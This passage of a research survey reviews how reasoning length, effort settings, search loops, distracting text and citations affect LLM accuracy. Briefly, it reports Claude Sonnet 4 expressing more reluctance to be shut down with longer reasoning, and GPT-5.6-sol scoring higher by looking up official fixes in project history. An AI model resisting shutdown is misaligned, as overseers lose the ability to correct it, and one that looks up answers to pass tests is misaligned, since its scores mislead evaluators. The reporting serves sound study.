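Asking the model to check its own work is unreliable, because the check is another task it can get wrong. Sinha and colleagues told models to verify the running total on every turn. This helped Gemma 3 models at first, but the extra text filled their input, and their accuracy collapsed sooner than it did without the checks. The Qwen3 reasoning models barely improved and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while checking. Removing old turns from the input worked better, because it removed the old errors. Old turns can be removed only when the latest result contains everything the model needs for the next step.

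Another option is to go back to the last correct step and try again. When Zhu and colleagues generated several new continuations from that point, at least one reached the right answer for more than 20% of the failed chains. In practice, a system has to find the right point and choose among the continuations without knowing the answer. Their method, GUARD, uses the model's uncertainty, which tended to jump at the first error. When a new step begins with unusually high uncertainty, GUARD generates three short continuations and keeps the one with the lowest average uncertainty. The table shows average accuracy on eight sets of questions in mathematics, science and programming:

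| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 32B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary chain | 36.2% | 51.3% | 61.8% |
| Best of several full chains | 42.6% | 53.4% | 63.1% |
| Reflexion (retries after feedback) | 43.8% | 58.2% | 68.9% |
| GUARD | 45.0% | 59.8% | 71.3% |

GUARD used 11–14% more tokens than one ordinary chain, while generating several full chains took more than three times as many. Reflexion relied on outside signals about whether an answer was correct, which a live system often doesn't have.

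The table overstates the benefit of retrying steps because GUARD also makes the model stop reasoning when it hesitates near its token limit. Without that feature, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 53.0%, only 1.7 points more than with an ordinary chain.

Restarting also fails if it begins after the original mistake. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made*, point out that the first step that looks wrong may result from an earlier mistake. If a model misreads a weekly cost as a daily one, all the later arithmetic can be correct, and the mistake may become noticeable only when the yearly total is far too high. Restarting just before the total would keep the misreading. Their method checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones and supports the next, then looks back for the likely source of the error.

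With a majority vote, the system doesn't have to find the error. It generates several chains for the same question and takes the most common answer. This works when the chains make different mistakes. If each of three independent chains is right 60% of the time, at least two of them are right 65% of the time. But if most chains misread the question in the same way, the vote selects their wrong answer.

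The measured gains from voting are modest. In Zhu and colleagues' tests of Llama 3.1 8B on five sets of mathematics problems, voting raised average accuracy from 19.6% to 21.1%, compared with 19.9% when the model reviewed and revised its own answer. On the running-total task, Sinha and colleagues let Gemma 3 12B cast as many votes per turn as fit within the number of tokens used by one written chain. Voting helped only slightly, and the written chain was much more accurate.

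## How much reasoning to allow

If a chain of thought is too short, the model has to do too much in each step. If it is too long, the model has more chances to make a mistake or abandon a correct answer.

### Why accuracy rises and then falls

*When More is Less* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses addition problems to explain why reasoning of some intermediate length works best. The sum 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 + 7, for example, contains six additions, which a model can do one at a time in six steps or three at a time in two harder steps.

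Suppose a task has T additions and the model takes N steps, so each step covers T/N of them. The model can go wrong in two ways at each step. It can set up the wrong sub-problem, with probability T/C, or it can set up the right one and miscalculate, with probability (T/N)/M. Here, M measures the model's ability and C is the longest task it can handle. As in the simple formula for error propagation, any wrong step ruins the answer, so accuracy is proportional to:

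[(1 − T/C) × (1 − T/(N × M))]^N

Taking more steps makes each calculation easier, but each step adds another chance of a wrong set-up. With invented values of T = 24, M = 48 and C = 2,400, the formula gives an accuracy of 50% for one step, 56% for four and 44% for 32. If the model is half as able (M = 24), the best length rises from four steps to eight, because the model needs smaller sub-problems. For the original model, doubling the length of the task raises the best length from four steps to six.

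Wu and colleagues trained small models on sums and controlled how many additions went into each step. On sums with 24 additions, accuracy fell from 96% with 5 steps to 89% with 12 and 68% with 24.

They also had Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models write 60 solutions to each of 30 hard competition problems. Solutions with 14 steps were the most accurate for the 1.5-billion-parameter model, compared with 4 steps for the 72-billion-parameter one. Those numbers don't apply to current reasoning models, which use many steps to check and correct their work.

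### Whether long chains cause wrong answers

*Between Underthinking and Overthinking* (2025) reports that wrong responses are significantly longer than right ones. This could happen even if length did no harm, because hard questions tend to produce both long chains and wrong answers.

Comparing several chains for the same question rules out that explanation. In *Don't Overthink it. Preferring Shorter Thinking Chains for Improved LLM Reasoning* (2025), the shortest chain for a mathematics question was right more often than a random one, by an average of 2.2 to 15.7 points depending on the model. Across all the tests, the longest chains did 5.4 to 18.8 points worse than random ones. But confusion during one attempt may cause both a longer chain and a wrong answer, as a commenter points out under *Inverse scaling in test time compute*, a post on the forum LessWrong.

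To test whether reasoning length affects accuracy, researchers have to change the length while keeping the model and question the same. Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) did this with three small reasoning models in *Does Thinking More always Help?*. Whenever a model was about to stop reasoning, they replaced the stop with the word "Wait". On all three sets of mathematics problems, accuracy rose at first and then fell. In one case, it rose from 82.2% with an average of 385 tokens to 87.3% with 1,100, then fell to 70.3% with 15,980.

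Forcing a model to continue can therefore cause errors. But "Wait" also hints that the answer so far is wrong, and ordinary systems don't make a model continue for thousands of tokens after it has finished. *When More Thinking Hurts* (Zhou, Ling and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar decline in two larger models. Its accuracy figures are unreliable, however, because many can't result from answering 60 problems once each.

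### Right answers that models later abandon

In *Thinking Past the Answer*, Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026) looked for the first point in a chain where the model could give the right answer. They cut each finished chain short at every line break in turn, and also tested the model with no reasoning at all. Each time, they added a sentence saying that the model had suddenly found the answer, which made it answer immediately. The shortest beginning that produced the right answer was the reasoning the model had needed.

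Anything after that is overthinking. It is "verbose" if the final answer is still right and "harmful" if the final answer is wrong. The table shows accuracy for two text models on GPQA (difficult science questions) and AIME 2025 (competition mathematics):

| Model and questions | No reasoning | Full chain | Stopped at first right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, GPQA | 37.0% | 55.8% | 77.9% |
| InternS1, GPQA | 37.3% | 64.4% | 84.7% |
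| Qwen3, AIME | 25.0% | 58.3% | 91.7% |
| InternS1, AIME | 11.1% | 38.9% | 72.2% |

The gap between the last two columns is the share of questions on which the model had the right answer at some point but ended with a wrong one. It was 20–22% on GPQA and 33% on AIME, which has only 30 questions. Full chains still did much better than no reasoning.

No real system could achieve the results in the last column, because finding the first right answer requires the answer key. Those results also count lucky guesses. Qwen3's GPQA chains averaged 125 steps, and a model that keeps switching between four options will probably reach the right one eventually.

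Caldarella and colleagues argue that luck is not the main reason models abandon right answers. If it were, models should do so more often on multiple-choice questions, where guessing is easier. In their main tests, which used five models and questions about images, the rate was 11% for multiple-choice questions and 24% for free-form ones. They suggest that a list of options keeps the model checking known candidates, while a free-form question makes it easier to move away from the right answer. But the two groups contained different questions, so the free-form ones may simply have been harder.

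Misreading the image or making a logical error led models to abandon right answers more often than calculation mistakes, which were rarely the main reason. Asked which animal would decrease if gulls disappeared from a food web, one model correctly answered krill, then changed its answer to herring, even though it said in its explanation that herring would increase.

Shorter reasoning did not solve the problem. Caldarella and colleagues tried stopping a chain once its answer had stayed the same for several steps in a row:

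| Stopping rule | Accuracy | Average steps | Right answer abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| No early stopping | 66.5% | 17.2 | 10.1% |
| Same answer for 5 steps | 64.3% | 8.9 | 18.4% |
| Same answer for 2 steps | 63.2% | 5.1 | 14.1% |

The rule cut reasoning length by half or more, but accuracy fell and models ended up abandoning more right answers. This is probably because some chains move from a right answer to a wrong one and later return to the right one. If the wrong answer lasts long enough to trigger the rule, the model can't recover.

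### Tasks designed to make long reasoning fail

Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, built tasks on which longer reasoning might lower accuracy and tested nine reasoning models on them. In one setup, they requested different amounts of reasoning. In the other, they let the model choose how much to reason, collected five responses per question and sorted them by length. The first setup is better evidence that longer reasoning causes errors, because in the second, confusion could cause both the longer reasoning and the wrong answer.

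| Task | What went wrong with longer reasoning | Models clearly affected |
|---|---|---|
| Counting two objects among irrelevant mathematics or code | The model returned to the irrelevant details | Claude Opus 4, and DeepSeek-R1 with mathematics |
| Trivial questions worded like famous paradoxes | The model applied a complicated known solution | Claude Opus 4, DeepSeek-R1 |
| Predicting a student's grade from daily habits | Sleep and stress gained influence over study hours | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 3.7, o3-mini |
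| Logic puzzles with many clues | The model tested needless possibilities and doubted sound deductions | All models, mainly in the sorted responses |
| Questions about being shut down | The model expressed more reluctance | Claude Sonnet 4 |

One counting question mentioned an apple and an orange, added irrelevant probabilities, and asked how many fruits there were. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on such questions fell from nearly 100% to about 85–90% in both setups. DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 70% to 30% with five distracting statements, but only in the sorted responses, so confusion may explain much of that drop. OpenAI's o3 was more stable, and when the distraction was code, asking it to reason more improved its accuracy.

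Giving the models 8 or 16 example students with their grades largely stopped them from relying on the wrong student habits to predict grades. In the shutdown questions, the share of Claude Sonnet 4's answers that accepted being turned off fell from 60% to 47% with more reasoning, while o3's rose from 72% to 76%. Most of the other safety questions showed little or no trend.

Gema and colleagues found no such losses on standard arithmetic tests, so their results show that the problem exists but not how common it is. No one seems to have directly repeated their tasks on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Lost in the Noise*, which also sorted responses by length and found that longer ones did worse on all its question sets when the prompt contained distracting text.

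### Effort settings on newer models

Many reasoning models now have an effort setting, which changes how much they reason about the same question. Four tests measured its effect. *Argo-Bench* (2026) uses long data-analysis tasks, and *CaveBench* (2026) asks about physical experiments shown in images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tests close inspection of images, and *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* (2026) tests words such as "this", whose meaning depends on the situation.

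| Test | Model | Lowest setting shown | Highest setting shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Argo-Bench* | Claude Opus 5.5 | 32.6 | 59.5 |
| *Argo-Bench* | GPT-6 Astra | 33.3 | 51.8 |
| *Argo-Bench* | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 18.3 | 26.2 |
| *CaveBench* | Sol | 59.5 | 74.0 |
| *CaveBench* | Gemini | 15.5 | 8.0 |
| Close inspection | GPT-5.5 | 2.4 | 10.6 |
| Ambiguous words | GPT-5.2 | 15.6 | 94.2 |

More reasoning effort usually helped, sometimes a great deal, but it did little when the model couldn't see the necessary detail. On the inspection test, GPT-5.5's highest reasoning setting cost nearly a hundred times as much as no reasoning, and Claude Fable 5 didn't improve at 31 times the cost.

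Raising reasoning effort to the top setting often adds little. *The Reasoning Tax* (Wani, Dholakia and Ellison, 2026) reports that moving GPT-5.5 from high to extra-high effort added 0.3 points on GPQA and 1.3 on a harder expert test. In the ambiguity test, accuracy fell at the top setting for Claude Opus 4.6 and two Gemini 3 models.

In *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.6-sol's results on 89 computer tasks at high and extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, the model solved five tasks it had failed at high effort, but failed eight it had solved. Each task ran only once per setting, so the extra reasoning may not have caused the losses. In a follow-up with repeated runs, such reversals were about as common as chance would produce.

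The effect on cost is clearer. On tasks that a model solved at every reasoning setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. But turning reasoning off didn't always save money. With reasoning off, GPT-5.6-luna needed 21.5 calls per task, compared with 5.4 at low effort, and cost 4.6 times as much.

Higher effort can also raise a score because the model looks up the answer more often. On one set of programming tasks, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra-high effort. At extra-high effort, it solved 77.3% of the tasks with that history available and 59.1% after the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access.

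### Choosing a limit without stopping too soon

A model can also reason too little. *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) finds that each question has a rough minimum number of tokens, below which the model fails. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows the effect with GPT-5.4 on problems about which things are in front of or behind others. On problems of size 1,024, the model remained nearly perfect at medium and high effort, but at low effort its score for handling two equivalent versions of a problem fell to 78.0%.

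A strict token limit is riskier than a low effort setting because it can cut off a chain before it reaches an answer. *Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) compared a strict limit of about 4,000 tokens with one that let chains finish, using a majority vote over the answers. Letting high-effort chains finish raised accuracy by 54.6 points on the half of the questions with shorter solutions and used 5,761 more tokens. On the other half, it raised accuracy by 31.5 points and used 23,697 more tokens. A team that sets a strict limit should check how many responses reach it.

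Extra reasoning is most useful on questions of medium difficulty. In *To Think or Not to Think* (2026), reasoning length made little difference on questions that models nearly always or almost never got right. On questions they sometimes got right, accuracy peaked near or slightly below the average length of the correct chains.

These questions are hard to identify in advance, but a system that can check its results doesn't have to. Sun and colleagues started each task at the lowest effort and raised the setting only after an answer failed a correctness check. For every model and test, this did at least as well as always using the highest setting, and it cost less for most of the commercial models. Part of the advantage comes from getting several attempts and knowing when one has failed. The method suits code with reliable tests better than questions whose answers nobody can check quickly.

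Without such a check, a system can use its token budget to generate several independent chains and choose the answer by vote. Ghosal and colleagues found that, with 16,000 tokens, this was up to 22% more accurate than one long chain. But they had forced the long chain to continue, which makes it a weak baseline.

Wu and colleagues improved on ordinary voting by grouping chains by length and counting only the three groups whose answers agreed most. They tested this on only 100 science questions, with two small models.

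Voting can also replace right answers with wrong ones. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (2026) compared single answers with a vote over 20 chains on 100 problems:

| Model | Hard problems solved by voting | Easy problems lost | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 18 of 22 | 10 of 78 | +8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12 of 19 | 10 of 81 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14 of 22 | 18 of 78 | −4 |

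Claude's net loss was not statistically significant. Even GPT-5.2, which gained the most, lost about one in eight of the easy problems.

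## Retrieval and reasoning used together

A model can search while it reasons instead of receiving all its documents at the start. It identifies the information it needs, writes a search query and continues reasoning with the results added to its input. It repeats this until it has an answer or reaches a limit. This loop suits questions that need several documents, but one wrong conclusion can misdirect every later search.

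### How a search loop works

A single search will probably fail to answer the earlier question about where a film's director was born. In a loop, the model reads the passage that names the director, then reasons that it should search for that name, which wasn't in the question.

IRCoT, an early method for combining retrieval and reasoning, alternated between reasoning steps and searches. In *Interleaving Retrieval with Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Knowledge-Intensive Multi-Step Questions* (2022), a 3-billion-parameter model using IRCoT outperformed GPT-3, which is 58 times larger but searched only once per question. *Search-R1* (2025) used reinforcement learning to train models to search as they reason. Two models trained this way improved on RAG baselines by an average of 41% and 20%, with the same search system and training data. These are relative gains, so a 41% gain would raise a score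 of 30% to about 42%.

A model that decides for itself when to use tools such as search is an agent. Deep research agents run dozens of searches to find an obscure fact or write a report. Yen, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in the Maze*, compared several search loops using the same model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. BrowseComp and DeepSearchQA are two sets of questions that take long web searches to answer:

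| Setup | BrowseComp | DeepSearchQA |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2.7 | 9.3 |
| ReAct: adds the full text of every result | 3.3 | 4.7 |
| Search-o1: summarizes the results first | 6.0 | 15.0 |
| SLIM: shows short extracts, opens chosen pages, summarizes the whole run at intervals | 20.0 | 34.3 |

The simplest loop, ReAct, did worse than no search on DeepSearchQA. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp runs, ReAct usually failed because web pages filled the model's input, while Search-o1 usually failed because it used up its allowed tool calls. SLIM avoids many of these failures by keeping the input short. But with this model, SLIM cost 12.5 cents per BrowseComp question, compared with 4.4 cents for Search-o1.

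### How a wrong guess steers the search

*Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?* (Wang, Feng et al., 2026) describes an agent that had to identify a snooker match played before 2022 and add up both players' points. The question gave the number of high breaks (long scoring runs) each player made. It also said the loser turned professional after 2010 and before 2017, and the referee became an international referee in a December.

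1. After a few searches, the agent picked the 2021 UK Championship final, in which Zhao Xintong beat Luca Brecel. It hadn't checked whether the breaks matched.
2. It gathered details of that final and called it a strong candidate.
3. It looked up when Zhao turned professional and found 2016, which is in the right range. It counted this as a match, although the clue was about the loser and Zhao had won.
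4. It searched for the month in which the referee had qualified, found no date, and kept the same match anyway.

The agent never found the right match, whose total was 1,419 points. After it settled on the wrong final, it searched for information about the people in that final, so the results were unlikely to point to another match. Those results could still seem to confirm the guess, because a clue as loose as a six-year range often fits by chance.

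This is one case, but Xiao and Yu (2026), in *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents*, tested the same process experimentally. They wrote small collections of 19 to 29 short documents about fictional people and events, and let models make up to eight searches and page openings. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer at the start. The table shows how much this lowered accuracy, and how much less often the searches returned evidence for the right answer:

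| Model | Accuracy lost (points) | Fewer runs that found the opposing evidence (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.5 | 55.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 42.0 | 41.0 |
| Qwen3-Next | 34.0 | 9.5 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 21.5 | 0.5 |
| GLM-5 | 21.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15.2 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −2.0 | −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | −2.0 | −2.0 |

The wrong suggestion changed the two GPT-5.6 models' searches, as in the snooker case. MiniMax, GLM-5 and Haiku found the opposing evidence about as often as they did without the suggestion, so their extra errors came later, when they chose which documents to open or weighed what they had read. The other three Claude models did no worse, so a wrong starting point doesn't always harm the search. Because the suggestion came from the user, some of the errors may have come from deferring to the user, and a model might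 question its own guess more readily.

Earlier failed searches can also keep an agent on an unproductive line of search. Xiao and Yu gave models either a history of ten fruitless steps or an equally long neutral history. The fruitless history made Qwen3-Next 63.5 points less likely to switch to a productive line of search. Seven other models became 3.6 to 17.4 points less likely to switch, and MiniMax was unaffected.

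An early guess matters more on some tasks than on others. In *Explore Before Committing*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) traced failed runs to the first error the agent didn't recover from. On BrowseComp, about 78% of failures began while the agent was still choosing a direction. On GAIA, a set of varied assistant tasks, the figure was about 6%, and more of the failures came when the agent put its evidence together. BrowseComp questions often leave many candidates open at the start. When the researchers ran an agent five times on the same question, its queries had little in common across runs by the third round.

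### Where research agents go wrong

Wang and colleagues collected 2,790 runs by agents based on GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5. They divided each run into segments, such as a group of searches or a decision between candidates, and experts marked the segments with a harmful error. The experts marked only 2.9% of the search segments, compared with 60.5% of the segments in which the agent chose between candidates and 51.8% of those in which it wrote the final answer.

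Part of this gap follows from the definition of an error, which excluded failed searches and tentative ideas. A poor query that led to a bad choice could therefore appear only as a bad choice. The figures show that agents often commit to a claim without enough support, but they don't show that the searches were good. Errors also don't always ruin the answer, since the experts found at least one in 36.9% of successful runs, compared with 97.3% of failed ones.

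Yu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents*, did count poor queries as failures. They compared GPT-5-mini with MiroThinker, an open-weight model built for research tasks, on BrowseComp and another search test, XBench-DS. The table gives the number of runs with each problem, out of 100:

| Problem | MiroThinker, BrowseComp | GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp | MiroThinker, XBench-DS | GPT-5-mini, XBench-DS |
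|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague or badly aimed queries | 47 | 41 | 4 | 3 |
| Relied on search extracts without opening pages | 17 | 20 | 3 | 0 |
| Ignored useful evidence it had found | 12 | 2 | 18 | 2 |
| Stopped too early | 4 | 20 | 1 | 75 |
| Kept following an unproductive path | 9 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| None of these | 17 | 14 | 72 | 19 |

The main problem varied by model and task, so a fix for one agent may not help another much. A team using GPT-5-mini on questions like those in XBench-DS would mostly need to stop it from finishing too soon, while MiroThinker more often overlooked evidence it already had. GPT-5 assigned the labels, which are only approximate. GPT-5-mini answered 41 of the XBench-DS questions correctly, so at least 22 of the runs labeled as faulty still reached the right answer.

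In the same study, Open Deep Research, a report-writing agent running on GPT-5, drifted away from the request in 51 of 100 reports and made claims its sources didn't support in 25. Step-DeepResearch, running on Step-3.5-Flash, drifted in only 7 but made unsupported claims in 80. Since the two systems used different models, the comparison can't show whether the model or the surrounding software caused the difference.

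### Reasoning models and misleading text

A search loop keeps adding unchecked text. *Lost in the Noise* measures how well reasoning models handle such text with NoisyBench, a test made up of 11 datasets: three on answering from documents, three on reasoning, three on alignment (such as social bias) and two on tool use. Seven models answered the questions with nothing added, with random documents, with an unrelated chat history, and with hard negatives, which are texts that look relevant but don't help. The hard negatives for the document questions came with the original datasets, and Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those for reasoning and alignment.

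The table compares scores with nothing added and with hard negatives on three of the datasets. MultihopRAG and MuSiQue require facts from several documents, while AIME25 is competition mathematics and needs no documents:

| Model | MultihopRAG | MuSiQue | AIME25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.0 → 33.0 | 87.3 → 37.4 | 87.7 → 83.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.0 → 31.0 | 82.0 → 45.5 | 73.3 → 70.0 |
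| DeepSeek-R1 | 70.0 → 63.3 | 80.0 → 67.2 | 76.0 → 41.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 77.0 → 72.4 | 85.0 → 64.3 | 93.0 → 90.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | 65.0 → 28.0 | 75.0 → 22.2 | 56.0 → 45.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.8 → 29.0 | 70.0 → 16.2 | 82.7 → 59.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | 73.0 → 26.0 | 60.0 → 8.1 | 41.0 → 26.7 |

With hard negatives added, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about 50 points on each set of document questions and less than 5 on mathematics. A likely reason is that a mathematics problem contains everything needed to solve it, so the model can ignore the extra text, while answering a document question requires choosing which passages to rely on. Random documents did far less harm, lowering Gemini's MuSiQue score only to 85.0. Hard negatives also affected some models much less than others. On MultihopRAG, gpt-oss-120b lost less than 5 points, while Gemini lost 51.

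The paper's headline figure, a fall of "up to 80%", comes from the 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the weakest of the seven. It is a relative fall in the harmonic mean of the 11 scores, from 32.4 to 6.3. A harmonic mean weights very low scores heavily, and this model's score on one tool-use dataset fell from 10.2 to 0.8. Without that dataset, the fall would be 51%. With an ordinary average of all 11 scores, it would be 45%, compared with 29% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These are still large losses, but they come from text chosen or written to mislead, so they don't show how much accuracy a model would lose with a typical search. Most of the scores also count a question as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, so a user who gets only one answer could see lower accuracy.

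Giving the models tools made them less robust. Agents that could use tools such as search and a calculator beat the same models without tools when no text was added, but did worse with any of the three kinds of added text. The paper suggests that agents trust their input too much, carry wrong ideas from one step to the next, and base further searches on them. This fits the snooker case, but the experiment didn't test these explanations separately.

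Longer responses were less accurate than shorter ones when the input contained distracting text. Without distracting text, longer responses were more accurate on some datasets, including MuSiQue. The more a distractor resembled the question, the more the models wrote and the less accurate they were. The distracting text could have caused both the longer responses and the lower accuracy, so this doesn't prove that a shorter length limit would improve accuracy.

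### When documents disrupt a sound line of reasoning

Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*, built a test that separates finding information from reasoning with it. Doctoral students wrote questions based on recent theoretical papers, listed the concepts needed to answer each one, and collected papers that explain those concepts. They also added papers that were on the topic but no use. Fourteen models then answered with different parts of this material:

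| Supplied with the question | Average of 14 models | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.9% | 64.2% | 65.8% |
| Useful and useless papers | 51.2% | 53.7% | 71.1% |
| Useful papers only | 62.9% | 68.3% | 71.4% |
| The list of concepts | 75.4% | 80.9% | 83.8% |

Twelve of the 14 models did worse with the full set of papers than with none, while GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash improved. Removing the useless papers raised the average by about 12 points, and replacing the useful papers with a list of their concepts raised it by about 12 more. So the models lost about as many points by failing to pick out the right ideas from useful papers as they did by being distracted by useless ones.

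Ying and colleagues suggest that a model often has a workable line of reasoning based on its own knowledge, but abandons it when given documents and fails to build a new one from them. The scores fit this explanation, but the evidence for the mechanism is weak. When another model classified samples of wrong answers, faulty reasoning and missing concepts were about as common when the answering model had the full set of papers as when it had none.

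The test's design may also have contributed to the loss. The researchers cut the middle out of any text over 30,000 characters to fit it into the models' input. If this limit applied to the whole set of papers, adding useless papers would have pushed useful text out of the prompt. The high scores without documents are also surprising, because the writers kept a question only if a model had failed it three times without help.

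### Which remedies worked

*Lost in the Noise* compares several remedies on three open-weight models. The table shows the harmonic mean of the 11 scores with hard negatives:

| Remedy | Qwen3 4B | DeepSeek-R1-Distill 8B | Qwen3 30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24.6 | 6.3 | 41.6 |
| A prompt designed for finding evidence in long inputs | 25.0 | 14.4 | 42.2 |
| Training on example answers | 16.7 | 14.7 | 27.5 |
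| Reinforcement learning that rewards right answers | 31.5 | 23.4 | 42.3 |
| The same, plus a reward for identifying the useful passage | 33.4 | 25.6 | 44.4 |

The prompt barely helped the Qwen models, and training on example answers made them worse, perhaps because it damaged skills they already had. Methods that repeatedly rewrite the prompt or keep notes for the model brought no clear improvement and sometimes removed information the model needed.

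Reinforcement learning worked better. In the last row, the model also gets a reward for copying or paraphrasing the helpful part of its input, which a judge model checks against a known reference. This makes sense because rewarding only the answer also reinforces lucky guesses and answers from memory. But the extra reward added only about 2 points for each model, and most of the gain for the two smaller models came from rewarding right answers. The size of the extra reward's benefit is also uncertain, because Qwen3 30B's score without any remedy varied by more than that under the same condition, from 35.0 in the paper's main test to 41.6 in this one.

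Search agents can also explore several possible answers before choosing one. Zhou and colleagues' system, HypoSearch, proposes up to five directions, searches each one separately so that an early guess can't influence the others, and compares the evidence. HypoSearch raised Qwen3.5-122B's score on a small BrowseComp set from 46.7% to 60.0%.

Much of that gain came from searching more than once. Running five ordinary searches and taking the answer with the highest stated confidence scored 58.3%. All the scores on this set are consistent with a total of 60 questions, which would mean the two methods differ by one question. HypoSearch has a clearer advantage in tool calls, using about 29% fewer than five full searches with this model and 35% fewer with another.

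Telling an agent to look for evidence against its current answer is a less reliable remedy. In Xiao and Yu's exploratory tests of such instructions, models sometimes opened more of the opposing evidence but became less accurate. This result is plausible for models that already find the evidence but misjudge it.

A second model can also review the run, but it often misses the original mistake. Wang and colleagues tested four models on 1,000 faulty runs. With a simple prompt, the models identified the first error in only 10–16% of runs. In the snooker case, most reviewing models identified that the agent had used the winner's date for the loser, but not that it had chosen the match too early. A more structured method, DRIFT, lists each claim the agent relied on, checks it against the evidence in the run and traces which later steps used it. DRIFT raised the rate to 20–24%.

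Even deciding whether a run contains an error is hard. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) planted subtle errors, such as a misread search result or an invented premise in a plan, in half of a set of agent runs. The best of 14 models scored 72.4% in English and 64.6% in Chinese, where guessing would score 50%.

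## Checking an answer by its citations and its written reasoning

Retrieval gives a reader sources to open, and a chain of thought gives steps to follow. Both make some mistakes easier to find, but neither proves that an answer is right. A source can support a false claim, and plausible steps can lead to a wrong answer. The model may also not have based its answer on the source it cites or the steps it writes.

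### Unsupported claims and false claims

To check citations, researchers split an answer into claims that each state one fact. They rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "he" with a name, and then compare it with the text of the cited pages. In large studies, a language model does this work and people check a sample.

The comparison shows whether the cited page supports a claim, not whether the claim is true:

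| | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| The page supports it | Ryan Coogler won an Oscar for *Sinners*, as the page states | Anne Archer sang Tami Lynn's song, as an altered passage states |
| The page doesn't support it | The temperature was right, but the weather page has since changed | Artemis II orbits the Moon, although the page describes a loop around it without entering orbit |

A citation check separates the table's rows but not its columns, so it would pass the claim about Anne Archer and reject the correct temperature.

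### One unsupported claim in nine

AI Overviews are summaries that Google's Gemini model writes from web pages and that Google shows at the top of its search results. Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026), in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, sent Google 55,393 trending US search queries between March 13 and April 21, 2026, and received 7,583 overviews. Grok 4.1 Fast split the overviews into claims and compared each one with the text of every page that the overview cited. This gave 98,020 results:

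| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| A page states the claim directly | 84.6% |
| The pages support it only in broader or less specific terms | 4.4% |
| No page mentions it | 7.0% |
| A page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| The pages disagree with each other | 1.4% |

The last three groups make up 11.0% of the claims. Because an overview contained about 13 claims on average, 58% of the overviews had at least one claim without proper support. But only 2.7% of the overviews had support for fewer than half of their claims.

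The automatic check gave the same label as a human for 98 of 100 claims, but it failed to find about 17% of the facts in a sample of 100 overviews.

The true rate of unsupported claims is probably below 11%, because the researchers didn't read cited pages on social media and video sites. If, in the overviews that cited them, those pages supported every claim that the other pages contradicted or didn't mention, the rate would be about 5.3%. That is too low, because a claim that one page supports and another contradicts is still in dispute. Assuming that the unread pages supported only the unmentioned claims gives a lower limit of about 6.7%.

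Weather and school closings also raised the rate. Google takes some of its weather figures from live data, and the cited pages had often changed by the time the researchers saved them. Only 48.2% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly for this reason.

Choosing more credible sources might not help much, because Xu and colleagues found little connection between a source's credibility and how well it supported the claims. Their sample also differs from ordinary use, since trending queries are mostly about current events and about half of those in the sample were about sports.

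### The medical audit

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026) tested Google's AI Overviews on 3,611 health questions in September 2026. The questions came from HealthBench, an OpenAI test in which doctors wrote specific grading criteria for each question. Google returned an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

The overviews contained 24,060 statements. About half had citations that the researchers could check, and 20.8% were factual but had no citation. The rest were headings, conversational text, or statements whose cited pages the researchers couldn't fully read.

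HallOumi, a small model trained to compare statements with sources, found support for 47.1% of the statements it could check. It was stricter than people, so Agnoli and colleagues corrected for its errors and estimated that the cited pages supported 56.7%, plus or minus about 12 points. One overview advised a parent to keep a child awake after a bump to the head, but none of the cited pages gave that advice.

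This is far worse than the 89% in the other audit. The medical topic alone doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims in their health category, though it had only 74 overviews. The HealthBench questions, which averaged 44 words, were longer and harder than trending searches, and support fell slightly as questions became more complex.

Measured citation support also depends on the method of checking. An earlier test of AI Overviews on non-medical questions, using HallOumi, found support for 67% of statements, compared with the 89% found using Grok on trending searches. One possible reason is that HallOumi judged whole statements, which can contain several facts. If a statement makes three claims and each has an independent 89% chance of support, all three are supported only about 70% of the time. A figure for citation support therefore means little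 unless the reader knows how the researchers split the text and what they compared it with.

### Whether good citations go with accurate answers

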